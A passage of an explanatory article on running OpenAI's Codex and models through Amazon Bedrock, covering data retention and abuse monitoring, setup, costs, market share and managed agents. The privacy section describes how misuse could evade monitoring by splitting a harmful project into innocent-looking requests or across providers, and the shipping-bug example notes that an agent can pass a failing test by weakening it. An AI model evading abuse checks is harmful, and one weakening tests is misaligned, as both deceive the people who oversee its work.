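OpenAI promises some customers of its own API a similar level of privacy. With Zero Data Retention, it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. Automated systems still check for abuse, but only one interaction at a time. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, such as when someone repeatedly probes a model's limits or spreads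 a project over several accounts.

AWS could miss the same kinds of misuse on Bedrock. If someone splits a harmful project into questions that each look innocent, the classifier may flag none of them, and AWS then keeps nothing to check later. A person could also split the work between Bedrock and OpenAI's API, so that neither company sees all of it.

Anthropic takes a stricter approach with its Claude Fable 5 models. AWS generally has to keep all their traffic for up to 30 days, including traffic no classifier has flagged, and its staff may review it. Anthropic argues that this helps catch new kinds of attacks and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An investigator can go back to earlier requests once a later one looks suspicious.

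Many customers, including regulated companies and European organizations, chose Bedrock because model developers never saw their data. In June, when customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic to use Fable 5, Securosis argued in *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that without this protection, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". AWS now says that it doesn't share content with any model developer, so the complaint no longer applies in its original form.

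Securosis also worried that US authorities could demand European customers' data from Anthropic. Keeping the data at AWS doesn't solve that problem, since AWS is a US company too.

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which aims to balance customers' privacy with monitoring for misuse. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and produce a narrow signal about the type of activity, without showing OpenAI's staff the text. The text stays either on the customer's infrastructure or with OpenAI, encrypted with a key the customer controls. If the system raises an alert, the customer can investigate and decide whether to share the text with OpenAI.

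Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, thinks this kind of system could make it easier for banks and health care organizations to adopt AI. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the design is feasible but that alerts will be hard to verify. He also points out that a system can't detect behavior over time without keeping some information, and that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer. Both commented in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

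Private Safety Processing reached Bedrock on December 1 as a preview for GPT-6 Cyber. Customers keep the retained requests and answers in their own AWS storage, encrypted with their own key. This should work well if a thief is using a bank's credentials, because the bank has a strong reason to investigate. It works much less well if the approved customer is misusing the model, since that customer also holds the evidence.

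## How does Codex work when it runs through Bedrock?

Codex combines a model, which works out the next step, with a harness, which carries it out on the developer's machine. When a company runs Codex through Bedrock, the harness still runs on the developer's machine, but the model runs at AWS instead of OpenAI. Setting this up takes a few lines of configuration. Ordinary coding works much as it does with an OpenAI account, but several features that depend on OpenAI's cloud are missing.

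### A small task from start to finish

Suppose an online store promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more but charges for shipping on orders of exactly $50. A developer opens Codex in the repository, the folder that holds the store's code, and asks it to find the bug, fix it and add a test.

Codex sends the model this request, standing instructions and a list of tools for tasks such as searching files, editing them and running commands. The model hasn't received any of the store's code yet, so it returns a request to search for the word "shipping". Codex runs the search on the developer's laptop and sends back the results. The model then requests the file `shipping.py`, where the code waives the charge only if the total is greater than 50. The model returns an edit that changes this to "greater than or equal to", plus a new test for a $50 order, and Codex saves both.

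Next, the model has Codex run all the tests. An old one fails because its author expected a $50 order to include a shipping charge. The model returns a correction to that test, Codex runs the tests again, and they pass. The model then returns a short summary instead of another tool request, which ends the loop. The developer reads the changes and decides whether to keep them.

The developer should check the old test especially carefully. Correcting it was right in this case, but an agent can also make a failing test pass by weakening it.

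Under cautious settings, Codex asks permission before each edit or command, while under looser ones it works freely inside the repository and asks only about riskier steps, such as using the internet. Longer jobs follow the same loop, but the model usually writes a plan first and revises it as it works.

### What moves to AWS

The shipping fix took seven calls to the model. With Bedrock, Codex sends all seven to AWS and doesn't use OpenAI's own API, according to OpenAI's *Use Codex with Amazon Bedrock*. The search, edits and tests still run on the laptop.

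OpenAI describes this as running Codex "locally", which could be misleading because Codex has to send `shipping.py` and the test results to the model on AWS. A company that already stores its code on AWS may not mind, but one that wants to keep its code on its own machines can't use Codex this way.

AWS's controls also cover only calls to the model. An administrator can use AWS permissions to block a developer from using GPT-6 Astra, but not to stop Codex from deleting a file on the developer's laptop. Whether Codex can delete the file depends on its settings and the laptop's protections.

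Codex may also be able to use other credentials on the laptop, including any that give access to the company's production database. AWS encourages some of this use. Its Agent Toolkit connects Codex to AWS's documentation and APIs so that it can help deploy and manage applications, according to *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE. I'd be more careful about granting permission to deploy and manage applications than permission to call a model, because a wrong command could take down a live service.

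In April, AWS supported Codex on Bedrock through the command-line tool, desktop app and Visual Studio Code extension. At general availability on June 1, it also listed two other programming tools, JetBrains and Xcode. By September, it listed the ChatGPT desktop app instead of a separate Codex app. Customers can also connect ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, to GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

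### Setting it up

Codex supported Bedrock shortly before the partnership launched. On April 25, three days before the event in San Francisco, Classmethod got the command-line tool working with AWS credentials and no OpenAI key, as it describes in *I tried Amazon Bedrock support for Codex CLI v0.124.0* (2026). At the time, the only OpenAI models on Bedrock were the open-weight ones.

The steps below follow OpenAI's *Configure Codex with Amazon Bedrock*, as it stood in August, and AWS's own walkthrough from June.

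1. **Get access to a model.** An administrator gives the developer's AWS identity permission to call the model on Bedrock. The developer also needs a recent version of Codex, at least 0.128.0 for the command-line tool.
2. **Set up AWS credentials.** Codex accepts a Bedrock API key or the usual ways of signing in to AWS, including a company's single sign-on.
3. **Make Bedrock the provider.** The developer edits Codex's configuration file, `~/.codex/config.toml`.
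4. **Choose a model and a Region.** These go in the same file, and the model has to be available in that Region.
5. **Test the connection.** In the command-line tool, typing `/status` shows whether Codex is using Bedrock. In the desktop app, the developer restarts the app and begins a new session.

For a developer who wants GPT-5.6 Terra in Ohio, the file would look like this:

```
model = "openai.gpt-5.6-terra"       # the model
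model_provider = "amazon-bedrock"    # who runs it

[model_providers.amazon-bedrock.aws]
region = "us-east-2"                 # Ohio
wire_api = "responses"               # the request format
```

A small request, such as asking Codex to explain one file, tests the setup better than `/status` alone because it also shows whether AWS accepts the credentials.

OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the default in August, before GPT-6 Astra was available. Codex sends its requests to the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint, according to Classmethod's test in April and a user's bug report in August, and that endpoint offers Astra only in Oregon. Unless OpenAI has since changed which endpoint Codex uses, a developer in Virginia or Frankfurt who wants Astra in Codex has to choose Oregon and pay the higher single-Region price.

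### Common failures

Some failures come from the order in which Codex looks for credentials. It uses a Bedrock API key if it finds one, and otherwise uses the developer's AWS sign-in. A developer who switches to single sign-on but leaves an expired key in place might keep getting errors from that key, even though the new sign-in works. Deleting the old key fixes this.

The desktop app and the Visual Studio Code extension can fail even when the command-line tool works on the same laptop. Developers often store keys and other settings in their terminal, and the app and extension may not read them from there. Putting the settings in `~/.codex/.env` and restarting the application fixes this.

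Model names have to match exactly, so `openai.gpt-5.5` works but `gpt-5.5` fails. A correct name also fails in a Region that doesn't offer the model. When Codex became generally available, GPT-5.4 ran in both Ohio and Oregon, but GPT-5.5 ran only in Ohio, according to AWS's *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 models, and Codex*. A developer using the Oregon Region who upgraded by changing only the model name would have got an error.

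Codex can respond slowly even when it is set up correctly. AWS says it queues requests at busy times instead of rejecting them. A coding agent makes many calls in a row, so even short waits add up.

The two companies also divide support. OpenAI helps with the Codex applications, while AWS handles credentials, permissions, quotas and failed requests to Bedrock. A developer who gets an error can usually tell which company to contact by calling the same model from a few lines of code with the same credentials. If that call also fails, the problem is probably on the AWS side.

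### What doesn't work through Bedrock

OpenAI listed these gaps in September 2026:

- **Cloud agents.** Codex can't hand work to agents in OpenAI's cloud, including those that review code, look for security problems or run from a web browser.
- **Cloud configuration and policies.** Administrators can't manage Codex's settings for everyone from OpenAI's service.
- **The cloud plugin store.**
- **Image generation and voice input.**
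- **Some tool discovery.** Codex may have trouble finding and using outside tools connected through MCP.

The first gap probably matters most to developers. With cloud agents, a developer can start a long job, close the laptop and check the result the next morning. With Codex on Bedrock, the harness runs on the developer's own machine, so the machine has to stay on. AWS offers Bedrock Managed Agents for running agents in the cloud, but companies have to build those agents themselves.

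The second gap affects whoever manages Codex for a large company. If 500 developers need the same permission settings, the company has to distribute the configuration file through the software it already uses to manage laptops.

OpenAI had listed the same missing features in August, except for the tool discovery problem. Bedrock itself still lacked image generation and connections to remote MCP servers in late November, so at least those gaps probably remain.

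A company that needs the missing features can have its developers sign in with ChatGPT instead, and can still buy the subscription through AWS Marketplace. But Codex then sends its requests to OpenAI, so the company loses the main security benefit of using Bedrock. It could use Bedrock for its most sensitive code and ChatGPT for the rest, though developers would have to remember which to use.

### Managing access for a team

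A single developer can manage with an API key, but a larger company will usually want single sign-on. *CloudWatch Coding Agent Insights* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setup in which developers sign in with their work accounts and receive temporary AWS credentials for a shared role that can call only certain models in certain Regions. When someone leaves, the company closes their work account and doesn't have to look for old keys.

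Organizations can also add their own conditions. According to the State of New Jersey's *Configure Codex*, the state's engineers must request access to an AWS account before they can use Codex, and they must complete the state's cybersecurity training before they can get one. The state has a parallel guide for Anthropic's Claude Code, so it apparently manages both agents through AWS.

Administrators can track how a team uses Codex by collecting its metrics in CloudWatch. The metrics cover tokens, response times, tool calls and approvals, according to AWS's *Set up OpenTelemetry for OpenAI Codex*. Small teams can send them straight to AWS. For larger teams, staff from AWS and OpenAI recommend running a small program on each laptop that adds the developer's name, team and cost center before forwarding the metrics (*Build visibility for Codex on Amazon Bedrock with OpenTelemetry and Amazon CloudWatch*,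 2026, reposted by HKU SPACE).

A manager can then see whether a whole department is using Codex or a few people account for most of the tokens. The recommended setup doesn't record what developers type, but it does produce a detailed record of each person's working day. The article therefore advises companies to show executives only team totals and restrict who can see individual figures.

The dashboard is less reliable for tracking costs. It counts tokens, and an estimate based on list prices can differ from the bill because of discounts, credits and price changes. Finance departments should instead use AWS's cost reports, which can break down the actual charges by the identity that made each call. The dashboard's metrics also depend on how each laptop is configured, so a developer who seems to have used no tokens all month may have been using Codex with reporting turned off.

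### Limiting what a team spends

Customers pay AWS by the token for Codex on Bedrock, with no fee per developer, so a team's bill has no fixed upper limit. The CloudWatch setup can send an alert when a person or team passes a threshold, but it can't block further requests. If an agent gets stuck in a loop on Friday evening, the alert may arrive within minutes, but the spending could continue until someone reads it on Monday.

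To enforce a limit, a company needs a gateway, a server that sits between Codex and Bedrock and can refuse requests. AWS published instructions for building one with LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many different models. The company has to run and pay for a load balancer, containers, a database and a firewall, according to HKU SPACE's *Set up OpenAI ChatGPT Codex with LiteLLM on Amazon ECS*. If the gateway fails, Codex stops for the whole company. Unless the gateway passes on who made each request, AWS's records may show only the gateway as the source.

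On December 1, AWS announced its own service for this, Amazon Bedrock Gateway. Administrators choose which models each user or group can use and set spending limits in dollars. A research team could have a higher limit than the accounting department, according to Kelly's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026). PR Newswire's *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能* (2026) reports that AWS checks the budget before a request reaches the model.

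The alerts lacked this, and it should spare many companies from building a gateway. But the August guidance for Codex predates the new service, so a company should test Codex with the service before relying on a limit.

But a hard limit can stop an agent halfway through a job. If the developer at the online store had reached the limit after the fifth call, Codex would have changed the code and the old test without running the tests again. Teams may therefore want an alert well below the limit, so that developers can finish what they are doing or ask for more money.

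Some spending also depends on how Codex sends requests. In August, the user apexethdev reported on Codex's GitHub page, in *Native Bedrock Codex GPT-5.6 Sol lacks explicit cache controls*, that Codex couldn't mark which part of a prompt Bedrock should cache for GPT-5.6 Sol. This led to a large volume of cache writes and a much higher bill, because cache writes save money only if Codex later reads the same text back. This is one user's experience with one model, but a coding agent resends so much text that any team using Sol has reason to check its bill for the same pattern.

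### What companies report, and Amazon's change of mind

Customers have published little about how well Codex works through Bedrock. When it became generally available, OpenAI quoted two companies, but neither gave figures, so their comments don't help another company estimate how much time it would save. The drugmaker Amgen praised GPT-5.5 and the other frontier models but didn't mention Codex. Autodesk, which makes design software, said its teams were "evaluating" whether the models and Codex could speed up their work.

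For a while, Amazon told its own engineers not to use Codex. In October 2025, after an assessment of about six months, it changed its internal guidance on Codex to "Do Not Use", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The next month, Peter DeSantis and another senior executive recommended Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool, in a memo. Amazon announced its $38 billion computing contract with OpenAI that month.

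The policy was awkward for a company that sells access to other developers' models. Some employees complained that they had to promote Claude Code on Bedrock but couldn't use it at work. One wrote that customers would ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon hadn't approved for its own staff.

Amazon later gave in and opened both Codex and Claude Code to its employees, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*. OpenAI said that AWS engineering teams were using Codex for internal tools and code review by December 1, 2026, but it gave no numbers. When Amazon lifted the restrictions, it said that its teams were still "primarily using" Kiro and that 83 percent of its engineers used it. Amazon has an interest in making Kiro look popular, but Codex was probably still a second tool for most of its engineers at that point.

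## How does Codex stand against other coding agents in companies?

Codex's closest rival in companies is Anthropic's Claude Code. In August 2026, Claude Code's revenue was about 70 percent higher than Codex's, according to rough outside estimates, but Codex was growing faster. GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Google's tools and Amazon's own Kiro compete for the same developers. Adding Codex to Bedrock gave AWS customers another strong agent, but there is little public evidence that many companies switched to Codex because it was on Bedrock.

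### The main competitors

All of these tools combine a model with a harness that can read code, edit it and run tests. Developers use Claude Code in a terminal, a code editor or cloud sessions, according to Sacra, so it is available in mostly the same places as Codex. The tools differ more in who supplies the model. OpenAI and Anthropic build their agents around their own models, while GitHub Copilot and Cursor let developers choose among models from several companies. A developer can therefore use Claude every day without opening Claude Code.

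| Tool | Seller | Models | Main ways to buy | How companies pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | OpenAI | OpenAI's | OpenAI, AWS, Azure, Google Cloud | Subscription or tokens |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Claude | Anthropic, AWS, Azure, Google Cloud | Subscription or tokens |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub, owned by Microsoft | OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and others | GitHub, with billing through Azure | Per user, plus credits for agents |
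| Cursor | Anysphere | Several companies', plus its own | Anysphere | Per user, plus extra use |
| Gemini Code Assist and Antigravity | Google | Mainly Gemini | Google, Google Cloud | Mainly subscription |
| Kiro | AWS | Claude and others | AWS | Subscription with credits |

Individuals get Codex with ChatGPT's free plan or with paid plans that cost $8, $20 or at least $100 a month, according to Panto, which sells its own developer tools. Businesses can also add Codex-only seats, for which they pay by the token instead of a monthly fee, much as they would on Bedrock.

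Other sellers are also moving toward charging by use. A fixed price per developer worked well when an assistant mostly suggested the next line of code, but an agent can work for hours on one request. GitHub now charges credits for its agent features, and customers' use of those credits has more than doubled, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects office workers to adopt this pricing more slowly than programmers.

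This makes list prices hard to compare. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. A developer who uses Codex heavily on Bedrock can easily cost over $400. Most of that difference comes from how much people use the agent, so a company can't predict its bill well from the price of a seat.

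### How many people use Codex?

OpenAI's user count grew from under one million in February to about 20 million in August, but OpenAI changed what it counted over that period.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | Under 1 million | Codex |
| March 4 | More than 1.6 million | Codex |
| April 28 | More than 4 million | Codex |
| June 2 | More than 5 million | Codex |
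| Mid-July | More than 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| July 21 | About 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| August 21 | About 20 million | Probably OpenAI's coding and work agents |

OpenAI published the April figure in its AWS announcement and the June figure in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The March figure comes from Fortune (2026). The February and mid-July figures come from 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, and the last two from 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026).

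On July 9, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work. From then on, it mostly announced a single user count for Codex and ChatGPT Work. In August, the head of Codex said that Codex had passed 20 million users, but internal OpenAI data obtained by CNBC showed about the same total for all the company's coding and work agents. The figure more likely covers all of these agents, because the count a month earlier had included both products.

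So the figures don't show that five times as many developers used Codex in August as in April. Already in June, about 20 percent of Codex users were knowledge workers such as analysts and marketers, which left about 4 million developers. Even if the number of developers had doubled by August, they would have made up only 40 percent of the 20 million.

In July, OpenAI also let people use Codex more by resetting everyone's usage limits and keeping a five-hour cap switched off. Hours after OpenAI announced 7 million users, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 percent and extended promotional pricing for one of its models. Some of the growth that summer therefore came from generous terms, and it isn't clear how many of the new users would pay full price.

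In *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026), Constellation Research expected "a drumbeat of dueling headlines" as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public. The firm thought OpenAI's June report was meant to win back attention from Anthropic, but that the report's main claim matched what the firm had been hearing from others.

### What are those users doing?

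A weekly user might ask Codex one question or keep it running all week. The best information on how much people use it comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which uses OpenAI's data to compare people with personal accounts, people with organizational accounts, and OpenAI's staff.

More than 10 percent of users ran at least three Codex agents at once at some point each week. About 27 percent used skills, which are shared instructions for complex tasks. The researchers also estimated how long each task would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task of more than eight hours had risen almost tenfold since the start of the year. This measures what people asked for, and Codex may not have finished every task successfully.

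Organizations outside OpenAI had moved toward agents more than individuals had, but their adoption was still lower and more uneven than OpenAI's. OpenAI's staff work with the people who build Codex and don't have to worry much about the cost of tokens, so their use of it is a poor guide to how a bank's developers will use it.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, cautions that every figure in the study comes from OpenAI. Several of the researchers are OpenAI employees, and the paper discloses that two outside academics worked on it as paid contractors. I still trust the basic pattern, since OpenAI had little reason to publish that adoption outside the company was uneven.

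### User figures for the other tools

Anthropic doesn't publish the number of people who use Claude Code each week, but it said in early 2026 that the number had doubled since January 1 and that business subscriptions had quadrupled, according to Amplifying. Anthropic's research in June found that people use the tool for about 20 hours a week on average.

Panto reports that GitHub Copilot had more than 20 million users by mid-2025 and 4.7 million paid subscribers by January 2026. The first number is almost identical to OpenAI's in August, but GitHub was counting everyone who had ever used Copilot, including anyone who tried it once in 2022 and never returned. The paid subscriber count is a better measure of Copilot's business, although a company can pay for seats that its developers rarely use.

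By June 9, people had opened 5.1 million public pull requests that named Codex as a contributor, according to Amplifying. A pull request is a proposed set of changes for other developers to review. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated early in the year that Claude Code wrote 4 percent of all public commits on GitHub. A commit is a single saved change, and one pull request can contain dozens, so these figures don't show which agent wrote more. Most companies also keep their code private, so outsiders can't count it.

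Download counts are even less reliable. Amplifying counted about 675 million installations of Codex through npm, a service for distributing software. About 30% of them came in one spike from automated systems, probably machines that reinstall the tool every time they test code. Excluding that spike leaves 474 million.

### Which agent earns the most?

Claude Code almost certainly earned more than Codex this summer. It was ahead of both its main rivals at the start of the year. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at $2.5 billion in February, compared with $2 billion for Cursor and $1 billion for Codex in January. Annualized revenue is what a product would earn in a year at its current rate.

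By August 10, the data company TickerTrends estimated $15.1 billion for Claude Code and $8.8 billion for Codex. The Claude Code estimate was 1.7 times as high as the Codex estimate, down from 2.4 times in early July.

These estimates are rougher than they look, as 虎嗅网 explains. For Claude Code, TickerTrends started from Anthropic's official February figure and used its own data to project later revenue. It had no official figure for Codex, so it estimated OpenAI's total revenue from businesses and assumed that Codex brought in 45 percent of it.

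That implies about $19.6 billion in business revenue. Codex would be earning $5.9 billion if its share were 30 percent, and $11.8 billion if it were 60 percent. It would need 77 percent to match Claude Code, which is hard to believe because OpenAI also sells businesses ChatGPT and direct access to its models. Codex would therefore still rank below Claude Code even if the assumption about its share were far off, as long as the estimate for Claude Code is roughly right.

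The growth rates are less reliable. TickerTrends estimated that Codex grew 20.8 percent over four weeks and Claude Code grew 5.2 percent. But it treated Codex as a fixed share of OpenAI's business division, so the Codex figure is just the growth rate of the whole division. Claude Code's figure depends heavily on the final week, when the estimate jumped from $14.5 billion to $15.1 billion after barely moving for a month.

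Still, a slowdown at Claude Code is plausible. The article in 虎嗅网 argues that the developers who were easiest to win over had already adopted it. Anthropic's total revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this disappointing by the company's standards and blamed a run of Claude models that customers disliked and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. But Claude Code brought in only about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the summer, so the company's total doesn't show how the coding agent itself was doing.

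Adding up the tools' revenue would also count some money twice. When a company pays for Cursor and its developers choose Claude in it, Cursor pays part of that money to Anthropic. GitHub also pays Anthropic to offer Claude in Copilot. Anthropic can therefore earn money from developers who prefer a competing agent.

### Surveys of companies

InterCapital cites "independent enterprise survey data" that puts Claude's share of companies' coding work at 42 to 54 percent and OpenAI's at about 21 percent. These percentages match figures published in 2025 by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so describing the data as independent is questionable. The figures also predate nearly all of Codex's growth.

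These figures also describe models rather than coding agents. PitchBook (2026) puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54 percent, but a survey that asks which models a company uses for coding would also count Claude inside Cursor and Copilot. If the 54 percent comes from such a survey, Claude Code's own share must be smaller.

More recent usage data still favored Claude Code in the first half of 2026. Weave, which tracks AI use at more than 200 companies, found that active Claude Code users tripled in those six months even though the cost per user more than doubled. At the software company Workato, Claude Code accounted for 80 percent of AI coding use and Codex for 20 percent. The Information interviewed several companies in late July and found many engineers reluctant to give up Claude Code despite its rising cost. All of this came before GPT-6 Astra, so opinions may have changed.

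### How one company can produce three rankings

A hypothetical company has 100 developers and 50 analysts. It pays $20 a month per developer for Copilot seats, but only 50 developers open Copilot in a typical week. Forty developers prefer Claude Code and each use about $200 of tokens a month. Thirty developers and 40 analysts use OpenAI's agents through a ChatGPT subscription the company already had.

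| Measure | Copilot | Claude Code | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid coding seats | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weekly users | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Extra monthly spending | $2,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

Copilot leads in seats, OpenAI in weekly users and Claude Code in spending. A survey could produce another ranking, depending on whether developers were asked which tool they like best or the head of engineering was asked which one the company has approved.

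OpenAI can add users quickly because it reaches hundreds of millions of people through ChatGPT. Anthropic started with professional programmers, who use many more tokens. For a company deciding what to buy, I'd give spending the most weight, because companies rarely keep paying large usage bills for a tool their developers dislike. But a tool can also lead in spending because it charges more, so this measure doesn't show which product is better.

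### Which agent writes better code?

It isn't clear from public evidence how Codex compares with other coding agents in the versions that companies can buy now. PitchBook compares Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, which gives a model a real software project and a problem to fix, then runs tests on the result. Opus solved 69.2 percent of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 58.6 percent, so Opus failed about a quarter less often, a difference that developers would probably notice.

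Both models are now old. OpenAI has since moved through GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released several newer versions of Claude. Although Opus 4.8 had done so well on the test, Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic had been through "a rough patch" in the practical quality of its models compared with its rivals'.

In their own claims, AI companies mostly compare a new model with its predecessor. Anthropic says in its filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5. OpenAI made a similar claim comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. Neither comparison shows whether Claude Code or Codex would fix a company's bugs more cheaply.

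A controlled trial would be more useful. In early 2025, the research group METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterward they believed it had saved them 20 percent of their time. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now weak evidence about current tools. But the developers' misjudgment is still a good reason not to choose a tool by asking a few enthusiastic developers how much time they save.

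The amount of output can be just as misleading. In Johnston and colleagues' data, the median OpenAI employee in a legal job produced 13 times as many output tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that does not mean the legal department was doing 13 times as much legal work.

A company could run its own trial fairly cheaply. It might take 60 ordinary bugs, randomly assign half to Codex and half to a rival agent, and record how many fixes reviewers accept, how long the reviews take and what each accepted fix costs. It should include bugs from its oldest and messiest code, since public benchmarks may not show how well the agents handle such code. Bedrock makes the trial easier because both agents can use the same account, security controls and bill.

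### What changed when Codex came to AWS

Companies could run Claude Code through Bedrock before OpenAI's frontier models arrived. Until June, this gave Claude Code a decisive advantage at a bank that was reluctant to approve another supplier, even if the developers preferred Codex.

AWS has to retain more data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 models than from OpenAI's, and Mowshowitz mentions data retention among the problems that hurt Anthropic over the summer. A company with strict privacy rules may therefore find Codex easier to approve than Claude Code with a Fable model, though it could also run Claude Code with a different Claude model. But Codex's cloud agents are not available on Bedrock, which will put off some developers.

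There is much less evidence about what companies did. Neither of the customers OpenAI quoted in June reported replacing another agent. New Jersey's state government supports both Codex and Claude Code, and Workato's developers use both. These examples fit a pattern in which companies add Codex and let developers choose, which is easy when the company doesn't have to buy a second set of seats.

*AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Justin Copie, the chief executive of the AWS partner Innovative Solutions, describing a bigger shift: "We're now going to be migrating customers in droves to AWS." This is weak evidence about Codex, because Copie's company earns money from such migrations and he was talking about AI models in general. But he also pointed out that as more models become good enough for a job, companies can choose between them on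 cost, security and convenience, which applies well to coding agents.

Bedrock probably contributed little to the jump in Codex users, which began more than a month after Codex became generally available on AWS, right when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and put Codex in front of ChatGPT's existing users. Large companies also tend to take longer than that to adopt a tool. A security team that began reviewing Codex in June might not have let hundreds of developers use it until the fall.

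Switching also takes work, even when both agents run in the same cloud. A team that has written skills, connected internal tools and learned how to phrase its requests for Claude Code has to redo some of this for Codex. Switching will get harder as teams build more of their routines around one agent. Arriving on Bedrock in 2026 instead of 2027 may therefore have mattered more to OpenAI than it would seem from the early switching figures.

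### Amazon sells Codex and competes with it

Amazon earns money when AWS customers use either Codex or Claude Code through Bedrock, and it has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It also sells Kiro, which competes with both agents.

Kiro puts more emphasis on planning. It turns a developer's request into written requirements, a design and an ordered list of tasks, then has several agents work on the tasks in parallel, according to Kiro's *Move beyond AI coding to agentic engineering*. This would be excessive for the online store's shipping bug, but it could help a team building a new payment system find a misunderstanding before an agent writes thousands of lines of code.

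Amazon has kept investing in Kiro since it began selling Codex. In August, it released Kiro Crew, open-source software for managing several Kiro agents at once. Developers can have these agents investigate outages, sort bug reports or move old code to a new system unattended, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). In early December, LeMagIT's *Harnais IA* (2026) reported that AWS wanted to prove that its harness was at least as good as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. AWS is now adding features that let developers and business teams work together in Kiro.

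Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's worldwide partner business, told Haranas that "there isn't one model to rule them all". AWS sells alongside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has little reason to care which of their models a customer picks on Bedrock. It has more reason to care which harness, the application that runs the model, the customer's developers use. OpenAI controls Codex and can later persuade the customer to buy a ChatGPT subscription directly from OpenAI, while AWS controls Kiro and can offer different models inside it.

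AWS still has reason to support Codex, because every Codex request through Bedrock brings it revenue, and a customer who finds Codex unreliable there could take the work to OpenAI or Azure. But an AWS salesperson who recommends Kiro over Codex is recommending Amazon's own product, and customers should weigh the advice with that in mind. Amazon has already steered its own engineers toward Kiro, so the concern is more than theoretical.

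Amazon's advice to those engineers is more useful to a buyer. In October, it warned them against "tokenmaxxing", or treating heavy AI use as a sign of good work. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company wants employees to embrace AI but also to recognize when it doesn't help. Its revised guidelines for software engineers put results for customers ahead of how much AI the engineers use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026). AWS earns more when customers use more tokens, so its sales team may not give them this advice.

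## What do Bedrock Managed Agents do that a model alone does not?

Bedrock Managed Agents supplies the software and computing resources that let an OpenAI model work on a job for days instead of answering a single request. It stores the agent's memory, gives the agent written procedures and limited permissions, runs its programs and logs its actions. AWS operates the service, using the same harness that powers Codex. In early December 2026 it was in public preview, so companies could try it but not safely depend on it.

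### What an agent needs besides a model

A model alone can read a supplier's invoice and pick out the total, but it cannot look up the matching order in the company's database, wait a day for the supplier's reply or show an auditor who approved the payment. When OpenAI first promised this service in February, it wrote that agents were already good at reasoning and that "the harder part is operational".

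Codex avoids much of this work by running on a developer's laptop, where the files are in place and the developer is already signed in to everything. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI originally ran Codex in the cloud but went back to local machines because it was easier to get working there. An agent that serves a whole accounting department has no such laptop, so someone has to build an environment with the files and access it needs.

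Amazon lists memory, skills, identity and computing as the pieces companies had been assembling themselves. An agent also needs tools and logs. The table shows how all six apply to an agent that checks invoices, based on Amazon's announcement and AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*.

| Need | Use in checking invoices | What Managed Agents supplies |
|---|---|---|
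| Memory | Carry Monday's findings over to Wednesday | A managed runtime that keeps context between sessions |
| Skills | Follow the company's written procedure | A harness that applies the customer's skills |
| Identity | Read orders but not salaries | A separate AWS identity and permissions for each agent |
| Computing | Open spreadsheets and run calculations | AgentCore, unless the customer chooses otherwise |
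| Tools | Search the order database, send email | A harness that coordinates tools, plus connections to AWS services |
| Logs | Show an auditor what happened | A record of every action |

The harness matters more as jobs get longer, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and one mistake spoils the result, it will finish a 12-step job correctly only about 78 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, it will finish correctly about 94 percent of the time. A harness can help by giving the model the right information at each step, or by having it check its work before continuing.

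OpenAI's *Agents API*, a guide to the company's own service built on the Codex harness, describes the harness in more detail. The harness can summarize earlier work when the model's context fills up, split a job among several subagents and resume an interrupted session. A person can also redirect the agent while it works.

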